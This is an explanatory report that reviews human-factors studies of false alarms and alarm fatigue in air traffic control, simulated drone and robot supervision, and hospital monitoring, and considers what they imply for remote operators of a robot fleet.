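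Air traffic controllers have worked with false alarms for years, so they are an obvious group to study for the cry-wolf effect. Their software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 such alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

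Centers with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they had already spotted the conflict.

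The study shows that experienced people can work with many false alarms and still respond well to true ones. It is less reassuring about remote operators because a controller watches the traffic continuously and can judge most conflicts without the alert, whereas an operator may first learn of a problem from the alert itself. A controller who has already dealt with a conflict also has no chance to respond late, so early action hides part of what the researchers wanted to measure. When conflicts were harder to visualize, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied less with its alerts. Those cases are probably the closest to a remote operator's position.

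The controllers' alerts were also true far more often than emergency alerts are in the hypothetical fleet. Other counts in air traffic control are worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that such an aircraft was too low. The estimate was based partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether they were right to ignore the other alerts. According to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), controllers may come to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The system in that paper, which covers West African upper airspace, produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, or about one a day, compared with the fleet's thousand a day.

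### How trust falls and recovers

Research that Lees and Lee review suggests that people with little information about an automatic aid start out expecting it to do better than they would. They may keep following it for too long. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may still depend on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Obvious errors seem especially harmful to trust. When a person easily spots something that the aid missed, trust falls, even if the aid is better than the person at difficult cases. A collision alert about a plastic bag plainly visible on camera might do similar damage, because the operator can tell that the alert is unnecessary without seeing the hundreds of hard cases that the software judged correctly.

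Trust may then recover slowly because an operator who ignores alerts gets little evidence that they have improved. Suppose, as a simple model, that after each alert she checks, an operator moves her estimate of the alerts' reliability 5% of the way toward 1 if the alert was true, or toward 0 if it was false. After a long run of false alarms, her estimate is close to zero. Engineers then improve the software so that half of its alerts are true. On average, she needs to check about 14 alerts before her estimate climbs halfway to the new value. That may take less than an hour if she checks every alert, but if she checks only one in ten, about 140 alerts will pass first.

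Trust is unlikely to follow such a neat formula, and Lees and Lee measured it only after each drive, not from one alert to the next. The model still suggests that a company can't expect a software fix to restore compliance immediately. Operators would need to see the results of the alerts they skipped, or hear from someone they trust that the system has changed.

### Whether one bad robot discredits the others

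A fleet operator receives alerts from many robots, and a faulty sensor may make one robot's alerts much less reliable than the rest. An operator with component-specific trust would discount only that robot's alerts, while one with system-wide trust would judge every robot's alerts by a single impression of the fleet.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009; journal version 2010) found signs of system-wide trust among 36 participants, who did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automatic aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into a single judgment. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the unreliable aid made up half of the two-gauge system, so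 its influence is not very surprising.

Later experiments reduced the share of unreliable aids. Rice and colleagues describe one experiment with four gauges and another with eight, in which at most one of the eight aids was unreliable. Distrust still spread to the reliable aids, and false alarms spread it more than misses did. This fits Dixon and colleagues' suggestion that people notice false alarms and conclude that the whole system is error-prone.

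Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light. Those who read about a failure also gave lower trust ratings to unrelated equipment, such as the landing gear or the brakes. Trust fell more among people who said they felt negative when automation fails, but age, gender and income did not predict the drop. The surveys measured opinions about imaginary failures, and some of the wider distrust may be reasonable, since a passenger who sees the masks drop for no reason might fairly wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the plane.

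Lopez et al. (2022) write in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that it is unresolved whether people who lose trust in one part of a system, such as a car's adaptive cruise control, also lose trust in its other parts.

How far distrust of one robot should spread to the rest of the fleet depends on the cause of the false alarms. If all the robots run the same software and it mistakes shadows for people, a false alarm from one is good evidence about the others. If one robot has a loose bumper sensor, its false alarms are no reason to doubt the rest. Suppose 69 robots each send two emergency alerts a week, half of them true, and a seventieth with a loose sensor sends 138 false ones. Only a quarter of the fleet's alerts are then true. An operator who judges the fleet as a whole would trust alerts from the 69 healthy robots half as much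 as is warranted, and alerts from the broken one far too much.

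## How false alarms affected drone and robot operators in experiments

Flying a simulated drone or supervising simulated robots is closer to a remote operator's work than watching a single gauge, because alerts arrive while the person is busy with another part of the mission, and checking them means leaving that part unattended. The experiments below all used simulators, mostly with students as participants, and none used help requests from a commercial robot fleet.

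### A drone with an unreliable alarm

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone through a practice leg and nine test legs. On each leg, the pilot flew to a set of coordinates, circled the target there and used a camera to answer a question about it, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot had to spot small camouflaged targets. Gauges showed the condition of the drone's systems, and the pilot had to report any failure.

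The session included ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds. If the pilot did not report a failure within that time, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded. Some failures occurred while the pilot was only steering, which the researchers call low workload, and others while the pilot was examining a target with the camera, which they call high workload.

One group of pilots had no aid and had to find failures by looking at the gauges. Another had an aid that sounded at every failure and at no other time. The remaining pilots had one of two aids that the researchers describe as 60% reliable. During the session, the false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid gave one false alarm and missed three. The researchers told these pilots that their aid was imperfect and whether it would mostly give false alarms or miss failures.

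| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

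When workload was low and pilots had time to check alerts, every group detected every failure, and even the unreliable aids cut response time by more than half compared with no aid.

High workload reversed this result. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid missed more than half of the failures, although the aid sounded for nine of the ten failures in the session. They flew and reported on the main targets about as well as everyone else. They seem to have prioritized the task they considered most important at the expense of monitoring the gauges. A remote operator who is guiding one robot through traffic may likewise neglect an alert from another.

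The researchers also tracked the pilots' eyes to measure compliance directly. After an alert from the perfect or the miss-prone aid, busy pilots looked at the gauges within about four seconds. After an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid, they took 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took to look.

Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms first looked about 11.5 seconds later than pilots with the perfect aid, and responded more than 18 seconds later. Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining seven seconds or so of delay to pilots checking the gauges to make sure the alert was true. That figure is rough, because the averages for looking and responding may not cover the same events. Unaided pilots, for example, reportedly first looked after 19 seconds but responded after 11.5, which makes little sense if both figures describe the same failures.

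### Why the aid was worse than no aid

A pilot who distrusted the aid could have ignored it and watched the gauges as the unaided pilots did. That should have led to a detection rate near 92%, but the actual rate was 42%.

One possible reason is that busy pilots relied on the aid instead of checking the gauges themselves, then responded late when it sounded. The eye-tracking data can't confirm this, because the researchers reported how pilots divided their viewing time only for low workload, when pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did.

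Doubt may also have slowed the pilots after they looked. A pilot who expects false alarms may see a strange reading, wonder whether the alarm is false, and keep watching until the 30 seconds run out, while an unaided pilot has no particular reason to distrust a reading she found herself. The time limit turned some of these delays into misses. A pilot who first looked at 16 seconds had only 14 seconds left to decide. If failures had lasted a minute, more of the late responses might have counted as detections.

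In the gauge-and-joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms also did worse than students with no alarm. They took almost twice as long to respond to true alarms as the students without an alarm took to respond to the same failures, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They had far more practice with their alarm than the pilots had with theirs, so the pilots' result is unlikely to be due only to an unfamiliar simulator.

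Wickens and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that put the threshold for a useful aid at about 70% reliability. Applying that figure to a robot company's emergency alerts would be a mistake, because an aid's reliability can differ greatly from its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. The false-alarm-prone aid in the drone experiment was "60% reliable", but nine of its 12 alerts were true, a positive predictive value of 75%. Pilots were still slow to act on them. The hypothetical fleet's software is 99% reliable, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are true.

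### Few pilots and few failures

Each of the four groups had about ten pilots, and the published statistics suggest that only seven or eight per group were included in the analysis of detection and response times. If half of each pilot's ten failures came at high workload, the 42% figure is based on fewer than 40 failures, and one more or fewer detection per pilot would then have changed it by 20 percentage points.

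The aid's reliability clearly mattered more at high workload than at low, and chance would rarely produce differences that large. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid were also clearly slower than those with the miss-prone aid. The difference between their detection rates, 42% and 58%, is less certain. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.04, which fits a one-sided test, but an ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.07.

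Three false alarms are also too few to wear anyone down. The pilots knew before takeoff that the aid would give false alarms, and that warning probably affected their behavior more than the alarms did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how pilots respond to being told an aid is unreliable than about the effect of repeated false alarms. Distrust learned this way is a practical problem too. A new remote operator may hear from colleagues on the first day that collision alerts are nearly always caused by potholes, and start discounting them before seeing one.

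### Other drone experiments

Dixon and Wickens had already run two experiments with a similar simulated drone, but without eye tracking. When the aid missed more failures, pilots searched less well for targets, presumably because they spent more time watching the gauges. More false alarms slowed their response to system failures. False alarms also seemed to harm the search, but Dixon and colleagues later wrote that the measures were too weak to confirm this. They therefore used many more false alarms in their gauge-and-joystick experiment than the two or three typical of the drone studies.

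The eye-tracking results contain a similar hint. At low workload, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about twice as much of their viewing time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, though they had little reason to because their aid missed only one failure. The extra checking did not clearly reduce their time on the camera view, where targets appeared. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the camera view less and found 61% of the small targets at low workload, compared with 75% for pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid and 89% for those with no aid. These differences in target detection were not statistically firm.

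In another study, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson moved the unreliable aid to the harder task, target search, and gave pilots a perfect aid for the gauges. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alarms disrupted the pilots' other work at least as much as misses did. Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects when each person supervised two or four drones. These results matter more for remote operators than the single-drone results, because an operator who checks a false alarm from one of several vehicles stops watching the others.

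### A gunner who also operates a robot

The drone studies suggest that false alarms are the worse kind of error, but experiments with ground robots are less clear. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory studied tank gunners who also had to operate a robot. Chen and Joyner had earlier found that gunners detected about 30% fewer targets when they had a robot to look after. Chen tested whether automatic cues could help. Software signaled the direction of a possible enemy through a vibrating belt around the gunner's waist, sometimes with an icon on the screen as well. The gunner also answered recorded questions, which simulated talking to the rest of the crew.

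In the first experiment, 20 students had cues that were always right. With the cues, they found more enemy soldiers around the tank, drove the robot better and did better at answering questions. But the software did not point out civilians, whom the gunners were also supposed to report. They noticed 45% of the civilians without cues and only 28% with them. Even a perfect alert can make people less likely to notice what it doesn't cover. A remote operator with an excellent collision alert might likewise overlook a passenger having a seizure if the software has no alert for that.

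The second experiment had 24 students and two unreliable cueing systems. The false-alarm-prone system signaled all ten enemies in a scenario but also gave eight false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were true. The miss-prone system gave no false alarms but signaled only two of the ten enemies. Each student did three scenarios: watching video from a robot that drove itself, checking images from a partly autonomous robot, and driving the robot by joystick.

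Neither system was clearly better overall for finding enemies in this experiment. When Chen added comparable results from the first experiment to the analysis, gunners with the miss-prone system did worse than those with the false-alarm-prone one. Students who drove the robot by joystick also did better at the robot task with the false-alarm-prone system. These results are nearly the opposite of those for the busy drone pilots.

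The aids' different miss rates may explain much of the difference. The miss-prone aid in the drone missed three failures out of ten, while the one in the tank missed eight enemies out of ten. Alerts may also have been easier to check for the gunners, who had to look for a person in one indicated direction, than for the pilots, who had to interpret a gauge. Whether false alarms are worse than misses depends on how many misses they prevent and how long each alert takes to check.

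### The role of attentional control

Chen also looked at attentional control, the ability to focus on one thing and shift to another when necessary. The students rated their own attentional control with a 21-item questionnaire, and Chen divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

Students with lower scores did better with the false-alarm-prone system than with the miss-prone one. They followed its alerts and found about as many enemies as participants with perfect cues. With the miss-prone system, they relied too much on the absence of alerts and missed many enemies. This problem seemed to grow as the robot took more of their attention.

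Higher-scoring students responded differently. If they had followed every alert from the false-alarm-prone system, which never missed an enemy, they should have found more than 84% of enemies, but they found fewer. With the miss-prone system, they searched for themselves and found more enemies than the system had signaled. Overall, false alarms hurt their performance more than misses did. Chen suggests that people who struggle to multitask have to depend on automation, while those who multitask well prefer to trust themselves.

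A robot company would want to hire operators who can handle several tasks, but those may be the people most inclined to dismiss an alarm that is often false. A trust questionnaire might not identify them, because higher-scoring and lower-scoring students gave the cueing systems similar trust ratings even though they used the systems differently.

But the evidence is weak because the 12 students per cueing system were divided by attention score, so each comparison involved only about six people. The scores were also self-ratings, and people may misjudge how well they juggle tasks.

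Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, studied participants who each supervised four ground robots. A software agent called RoboLeader coordinated the robots and recommended new routes when conditions changed. Its recommendations were prone to either false alarms or misses, and were either 60% or 90% reliable. The type of error affected how well participants found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which required a lot of looking around the screen. Participants with better spatial ability did better at finding targets and editing routes.

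In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, an Army report by the same team, attentional control this time affected the secondary tasks, communication and watching gauges, more than target detection and route editing. An emergency alert that reaches an operator in the middle of another job could also become a secondary task. A test of how well applicants guide a single robot might then be a poor measure of how well they would notice the alert.

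### Accurate alarms from six robots

Correct alarms also draw attention away from other work. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared alarms that were 90% and 50% reliable. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) described the experiment more fully in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*.

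The 48 student participants each supervised six simulated search-and-rescue robots in an office building for 15 minutes. Their main task was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. When a robot developed a fault, such as a frozen camera or slow controls, they also had to drive it manually to the next point on its route. Each robot's route contained four faults, so a participant could face up to 24.

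"50% reliable" meant that half the faults produced no alarm. The experiment therefore compared many true alarms with fewer, so it can't show how false alarms affect an operator.

With the 90% reliable alarms, participants fixed more faults, the robots spent less time stuck, and more victims came into camera view. But participants marked a smaller share of the victims who appeared. Chien and colleagues think the frequent fault reports drew attention away from the camera images. Participants with the 50% reliable alarms selected robots through the camera images more often, which gave them more chances to see a victim. They may have done this because they couldn't rely on the alarms to identify stuck robots. The difference appeared mainly with a display that showed the status of all six robots.

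Participants with the better alarms also had more victims to mark, so their lower share does not mean that the whole mission went worse. It does suggest that alerts can interfere with an operator's work for reasons unrelated to distrust. Every alarm was for a real fault, and responding to it was part of the job, yet people overlooked victims on screen while dealing with faults. Trivial requests could have the same effect. The operator would have good reason to believe each request and might still overlook a person lying in the road on another robot's camera.

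In the 2012 paper, Chien and colleagues also reported that more frequent alerts improved performance but increased the workload participants felt. That trade-off may be worthwhile over 15 minutes, but it may not be in the eleventh hour of a 12-hour shift.

### From minutes to months

These experiments are good at isolating causes. The pilots in the drone study flew the same missions with the same gauges, and only the aid differed between groups. Company records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because operators with many false alarms may also have older robots or busier streets. The experiments are much less informative about long-term effects. People can learn to discount an unreliable alert within minutes, as happened in a single session, but alarm fatigue among remote operators would develop over months.

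Participants in these experiments received far fewer false alarms than a working operator would. In the gauge-and-joystick experiment, which had the most false alarms of those described here, one group of students received 32 in 40 minutes of testing. An operator who answers 100 messages a shift and works 220 shifts a year would answer 22,000 messages, of which about 70 would concern real emergencies at the hypothetical fleet's rates.

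In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber et al. (2019) used a simulation with 131 participants to study how time on task and the reliability of automation affect people who operate several drones. They note that most research on sustained attention uses simpler work, which doesn't require constant switching between subtasks. Studying the effects of time on task is more informative about long shifts than a 15-minute session is, but it still can't show how half a year of needless alerts changes what an operator expects.

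Months of practice could improve or worsen these results. Operators might become desensitized, or learn shortcuts that work for routine requests but fail in an emergency. They might also learn to recognize the camera images that accompany a real collision, and finish a check in two seconds that took a student seven. The air traffic controllers described earlier had years of experience with false conflict alerts and still responded well to true ones, which suggests that short experiments with students may exaggerate the harm.

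Motivation differs as well. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and a student who misses a failure loses at most a small bonus. A remote operator who misses one may lose a certification or have to live with someone's injury. That could make operators more careful than students, as long as they still believe the next alert might be real. Students also know that something will happen soon in an experiment, while an operator on a night shift can't be sure of that.

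Robot companies could study these questions by inserting realistic test emergencies into the normal stream of requests. To detect a difference between new operators who respond promptly to 90% of emergencies and veterans who respond promptly to 80%, a company would need about 200 emergencies for each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if a few operators handled most of them. The drone experiment had perhaps 40 failures per group at high workload. A fleet like the hypothetical one, whose software detects 9.5 real emergencies a day, would accumulate 400 in about six weeks without any tests. Following the same operators from their first week would be better than comparing veterans with newcomers, because some people who respond badly to alerts will leave before they become veterans.

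## What hospital alarm studies show and how far they apply to robots

Nurses hear alarms for years, and a patient can die if a nurse misses one. Studies on real hospital wards can therefore reveal effects that would not appear among students in a 40-minute simulator session. However, a nurse's work differs from a remote operator's in several ways that limit the comparison.

### How many alarms a nurse hears

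Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors raise an alarm when their software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, when a measurement such as blood pressure leaves its preset limits, or when a sensor has a problem.

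Of about 2.56 million alarms, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes from those patients alone. The other alarms appeared only as text on a screen, but Drew and colleagues counted them because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond. Including them raises the daily figure to about 1,250 per bed. A count of sounds alone would be of little use for remote operators, because they receive requests on a screen.

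Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm disturbances. They compared seven electrical traces of the heart with blood pressure and oxygen readings, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Toothbrushing, for example, can disturb the traces enough to look like a dangerous rhythm. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm.

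One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the traces, set off 45% of the alarms that the researchers checked. Excluding that patient, at least 79% of the alarms were still false. Another patient averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days. The alarm kept sounding for an irregular heartbeat that the staff already knew about, and for a heart rate that stayed around 130 to 135, just above the limit of 130. The nurse could have raised the limit and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but did not.

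### Correct alarms that need no action

A non-actionable alarm is one that calls for no treatment or consultation. All false alarms are non-actionable, but so are many true ones. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Treatment guidelines do not call for drugs if an episode ends within 30 seconds. Only 12 episodes lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening.

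*Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured separately whether alarms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were correct and whether they needed action. An alarm was valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and also led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. On a general ward, 39% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid, but only 1% were actionable. In intensive care, the figures were 76% and 13%. Of the 266 heart-rate alarms on the ward, 87% were valid but none was actionable.

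Better sensors alone would not have solved the ward's problem. Even if they had eliminated every invalid alarm, about 557 of the 1,431 alarms would have remained, and only about 14 of those, or one in 40, needed action. The other valid alarms resemble a robot's trivial and self-clearing requests.

### Filming how nurses responded

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Up to six small cameras in each room covered the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which a nurse could look in. Research assistants classified the alarms from the video, and a physician reviewed their judgments. The researchers measured the time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered or looked into the room, but only if the alarm could signal a threat to life and no clinician was already there.

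For each of these alarms, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes. They updated this count every minute, so the window for an alarm at 2:00 p.m. began at noon, and the window for one at 2:01 began at 12:01. They excluded the first two hours of each session because alarms in those hours had no complete window, which left 647 alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: estimated response time | Intensive care: half answered within | Ward: estimated response time | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
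|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

Bonafide and colleagues estimated the times by fitting a statistical curve to the data. The estimates roughly doubled or tripled from the lowest exposure to the highest. The lowest-exposure group differed clearly from the other two, but the difference between the middle and highest groups could be due to chance.

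On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms in the highest group within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than in the lowest group. But a quarter of the alarms in the highest group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, a delay the median alone doesn't show.

### Why the association is not proof of fatigue

A nurse's absence could produce the same result without any alarm fatigue. Suppose a child's oxygen sensor comes loose and sets off an alarm every 30 seconds while the nurse spends an hour with another patient. The child soon has a high count of non-actionable alarms, and most of them have long response times because the nurse responds to them all in one visit. The 58 ward alarms in the highest group may have come from only a few such absences. The researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, but their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child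 was.

A late response could also be sensible, like the reasoned discounting described earlier. A nurse who has just found a child well and the sensor loose can reasonably finish another task before going back. The study can't distinguish this from desensitization, partly because it counted only alarms from the same patient. If alarms dull a nurse's attention in general, alarms from her other patients should slow her too.

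Bonafide and colleagues concluded only that alarm fatigue could explain their findings, and they called for studies that also measured workload. Their larger study at the same hospital did more to separate the possible causes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that it covered 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes.

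The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* lists the factors that affected response times in 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients. Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster when they had only one patient, no family member was at the bedside, the child was on the complex-care service, or they had responded to that child's alarm before. Nurses with less than a year of experience were faster than their colleagues, and all nurses became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. The list does not include the number of recent non-actionable alarms, which was the focus of the 2015 study.

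Most of these differences look like good judgment. A parent at the bedside can call for help, so an alarm from that room is less worrying than one from a room where a child is alone. The effects of experience and time on shift are harder to interpret. Experienced nurses may have become desensitized, or they may be better at recognizing alarms that can wait. A nurse late in her shift may be tired, or may know her patients better.

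Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes this as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, they were picking out about one alarm in 235, a smaller share than the true alerts in the hypothetical robot fleet. This is the best evidence here that people can respond quickly to important alarms even when most alarms are needless.

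Fifty alarms is a small sample, and an average could hide one dangerous delay. The definition of an actionable alarm may also bias the results toward fast responses. If the researchers used their 2015 definition, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived in time to treat a problem that would have cleared by itself a minute later. A nurse who arrived later would have found nothing to treat, and the alarm would have counted as non-actionable unless the reviewers decided that it should have led to treatment.

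A later study in a general pediatric unit found that nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). They often judged that no further assessment was necessary, but the non-response rate alone can't show whether they were right.

### Reported deaths and injuries

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about medical alarms. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, cite the Commission's count of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function and five needed longer care. Zhu and colleagues write that the true number may be up to ten times higher. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common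 contributing factor.

Drew and colleagues describe a death that newspapers covered widely in 2010. A monitor sounded repeated low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, attribute all 98 events to wrong or late reactions. Calling the events "alarm-related" is broader and probably safer, since staff can't react to an alarm that never sounds. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, mention a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following surgery and did not turn them back on. The Commission's count also does not show how many dangerous alarms nurses answered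 in time, so nobody can use it to calculate how often alarm fatigue leads to harm.

### Fewer alarms without faster responses

Hospitals have found several ways to reduce alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites a program by Graham and Cvach that standardized the use of monitors and reduced their alarms by 43%. When nurses in two other units replaced the electrodes on patients' skin daily, alarms fell by 44% and 47%, while the number of high-priority alarms did not change.

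Adjusting the limits to each patient can also help. Drew and colleagues suggest that a heart-rate limit of 150 would have suited the patient with 211 alarms an hour, but with that limit no alarm would sound if the patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 149. Bråberg and colleagues cite a study by Shanmugham and colleagues in which workload was higher with default limits than with individual ones. A lower workload is a benefit, but it does not show that nurses reached patients sooner.

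Adding a short delay before an alarm sounds eliminates alarms that end within that time. Yousefinya and colleagues cite estimates that a 15-second delay can halve the number of blood-oxygen alarms and a 19-second delay can cut it by 70%. A 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have eliminated nearly all of those and postponed the rest by 30 seconds.

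A short alarm may still have been needed. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that most lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records could not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. A robot company's records could mislead in the same way if they didn't show whether an operator had started helping before a request cleared.

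Yousefinya and colleagues tested staff training in an intensive-care unit in southern Iran. The 60 nurses attended six workshops on electrodes, alarm limits, delays and equipment. Observers recorded alarms and responses for 100 hours before the workshops and 100 hours after. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms with an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

The improvement in responses is weaker than it looks, because the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245. Their share rose only because the total number of alarms fell further, from 694 to 522. True alarms nearly doubled, from 142 to 267. Training alone is unlikely to explain that increase, so the patients or their treatment may have differed between the two periods. The study had no control group to check this against.

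At Harlem Hospital Center in New York, response times got longer as the number of alarms fell. Afua Kunadu, a physician there, told a medical conference that clinicians might need years of reconditioning before they treated alarms as worth answering, according to The Hospitalist. Slow relearning could explain why response times failed to improve, as in the earlier model of an operator who rarely checks alerts, but not why they got longer. Staffing or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time.

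None of these results shows that fewer patients died or were harmed, and a single hospital could hardly detect such a change. Even if alarm-related deaths were ten times the Joint Commission's count, there would be about 230 a year across several thousand American hospitals, or fewer than one per decade at a typical hospital. Robot companies will probably have the same difficulty detecting a drop in serious injuries, which is another reason to measure responses to realistic test emergencies.

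### Doubts about questionnaires

Much recent research relies on what nurses say about alarms instead of timing their responses. Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, mostly quantitative, and included them regardless of quality. In one, 75% of nurses felt that alarms added to their physical exhaustion. In another, most described feeling indifferent when alarms kept repeating. These answers are good evidence that nurses find alarms unpleasant and tiring, but weaker evidence that nurses who feel this way take longer to reach patients.

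One claim seems to have become stronger as reviewers repeated it. Lewandowska and colleagues wrote in 2020 that 93% of nurses in one study said alarm fatigue may cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. Bråberg and colleagues cite that review as showing that 93% of nurses reported that it had done so. Their wording makes an opinion about what could happen sound like a report of what nurses did.

Questionnaire scores are also difficult to compare. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two Chinese surveys with average scores of 18.76 out of 35 and 26.38 out of 44. These are 54% and 60% of the maximum, but the questions differ, so the second group was not necessarily more fatigued. Survey findings also conflict on whether experience, workload and training affect alarm fatigue. Lewandowska and colleagues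 concluded that their review, which covered 389 nurses, did not show the level of alarm fatigue.

In Chen's study of tank gunners, people gave an unreliable system similar trust scores even though they used it differently, so ratings may reveal little about how operators behave. A robot company's software can log when an operator opens and answers each request, which is a better option than a questionnaire.

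Interviews are more useful for understanding why a nurse responds late. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses at three Chinese hospitals in early 2025. One nurse answered urgent alarms immediately but finished other work before dealing with minor ones. Another described a colleague who ignored a device sounding right in front of him, as if he had neither seen nor heard it. The first account fits a reasoned delay and the second fits desensitization, though the two nurses' recorded response times might look the same.

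Some new nurses did not notice an alarm beside them because they were busy with several tasks, while others stopped what they were doing for every alarm. The second habit may help explain why the least experienced nurses in Philadelphia responded faster. A robot company's quickest new operators may therefore not be its best judges of which alarms are urgent.

### How a nurse's job differs from a remote operator's

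People who are not responsible for a patient can also hear that patient's alarm, and each may assume that somebody else will go. Before the training in Iran, nobody responded to about 43% of alarms. Waymo sends each request to one available operator, so it is clear who has to answer. The operator also doesn't hear hundreds of alarms meant for colleagues, so she is less likely to suffer from the noise and headaches that nurses report. But if she overlooks something, no colleague nearby will hear the alarm and check.

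A nurse can visit the patient, see the child's color, ask a question and reattach a loose sensor, which also stops the false alarms it was causing. The walk is part of the reason hospital response times run to minutes. A remote operator can open a camera view in seconds, but she may learn less from it. If the camera is dirty or points the wrong way, she can't walk around the robot, and she usually can't repair the sensor that caused the alert.

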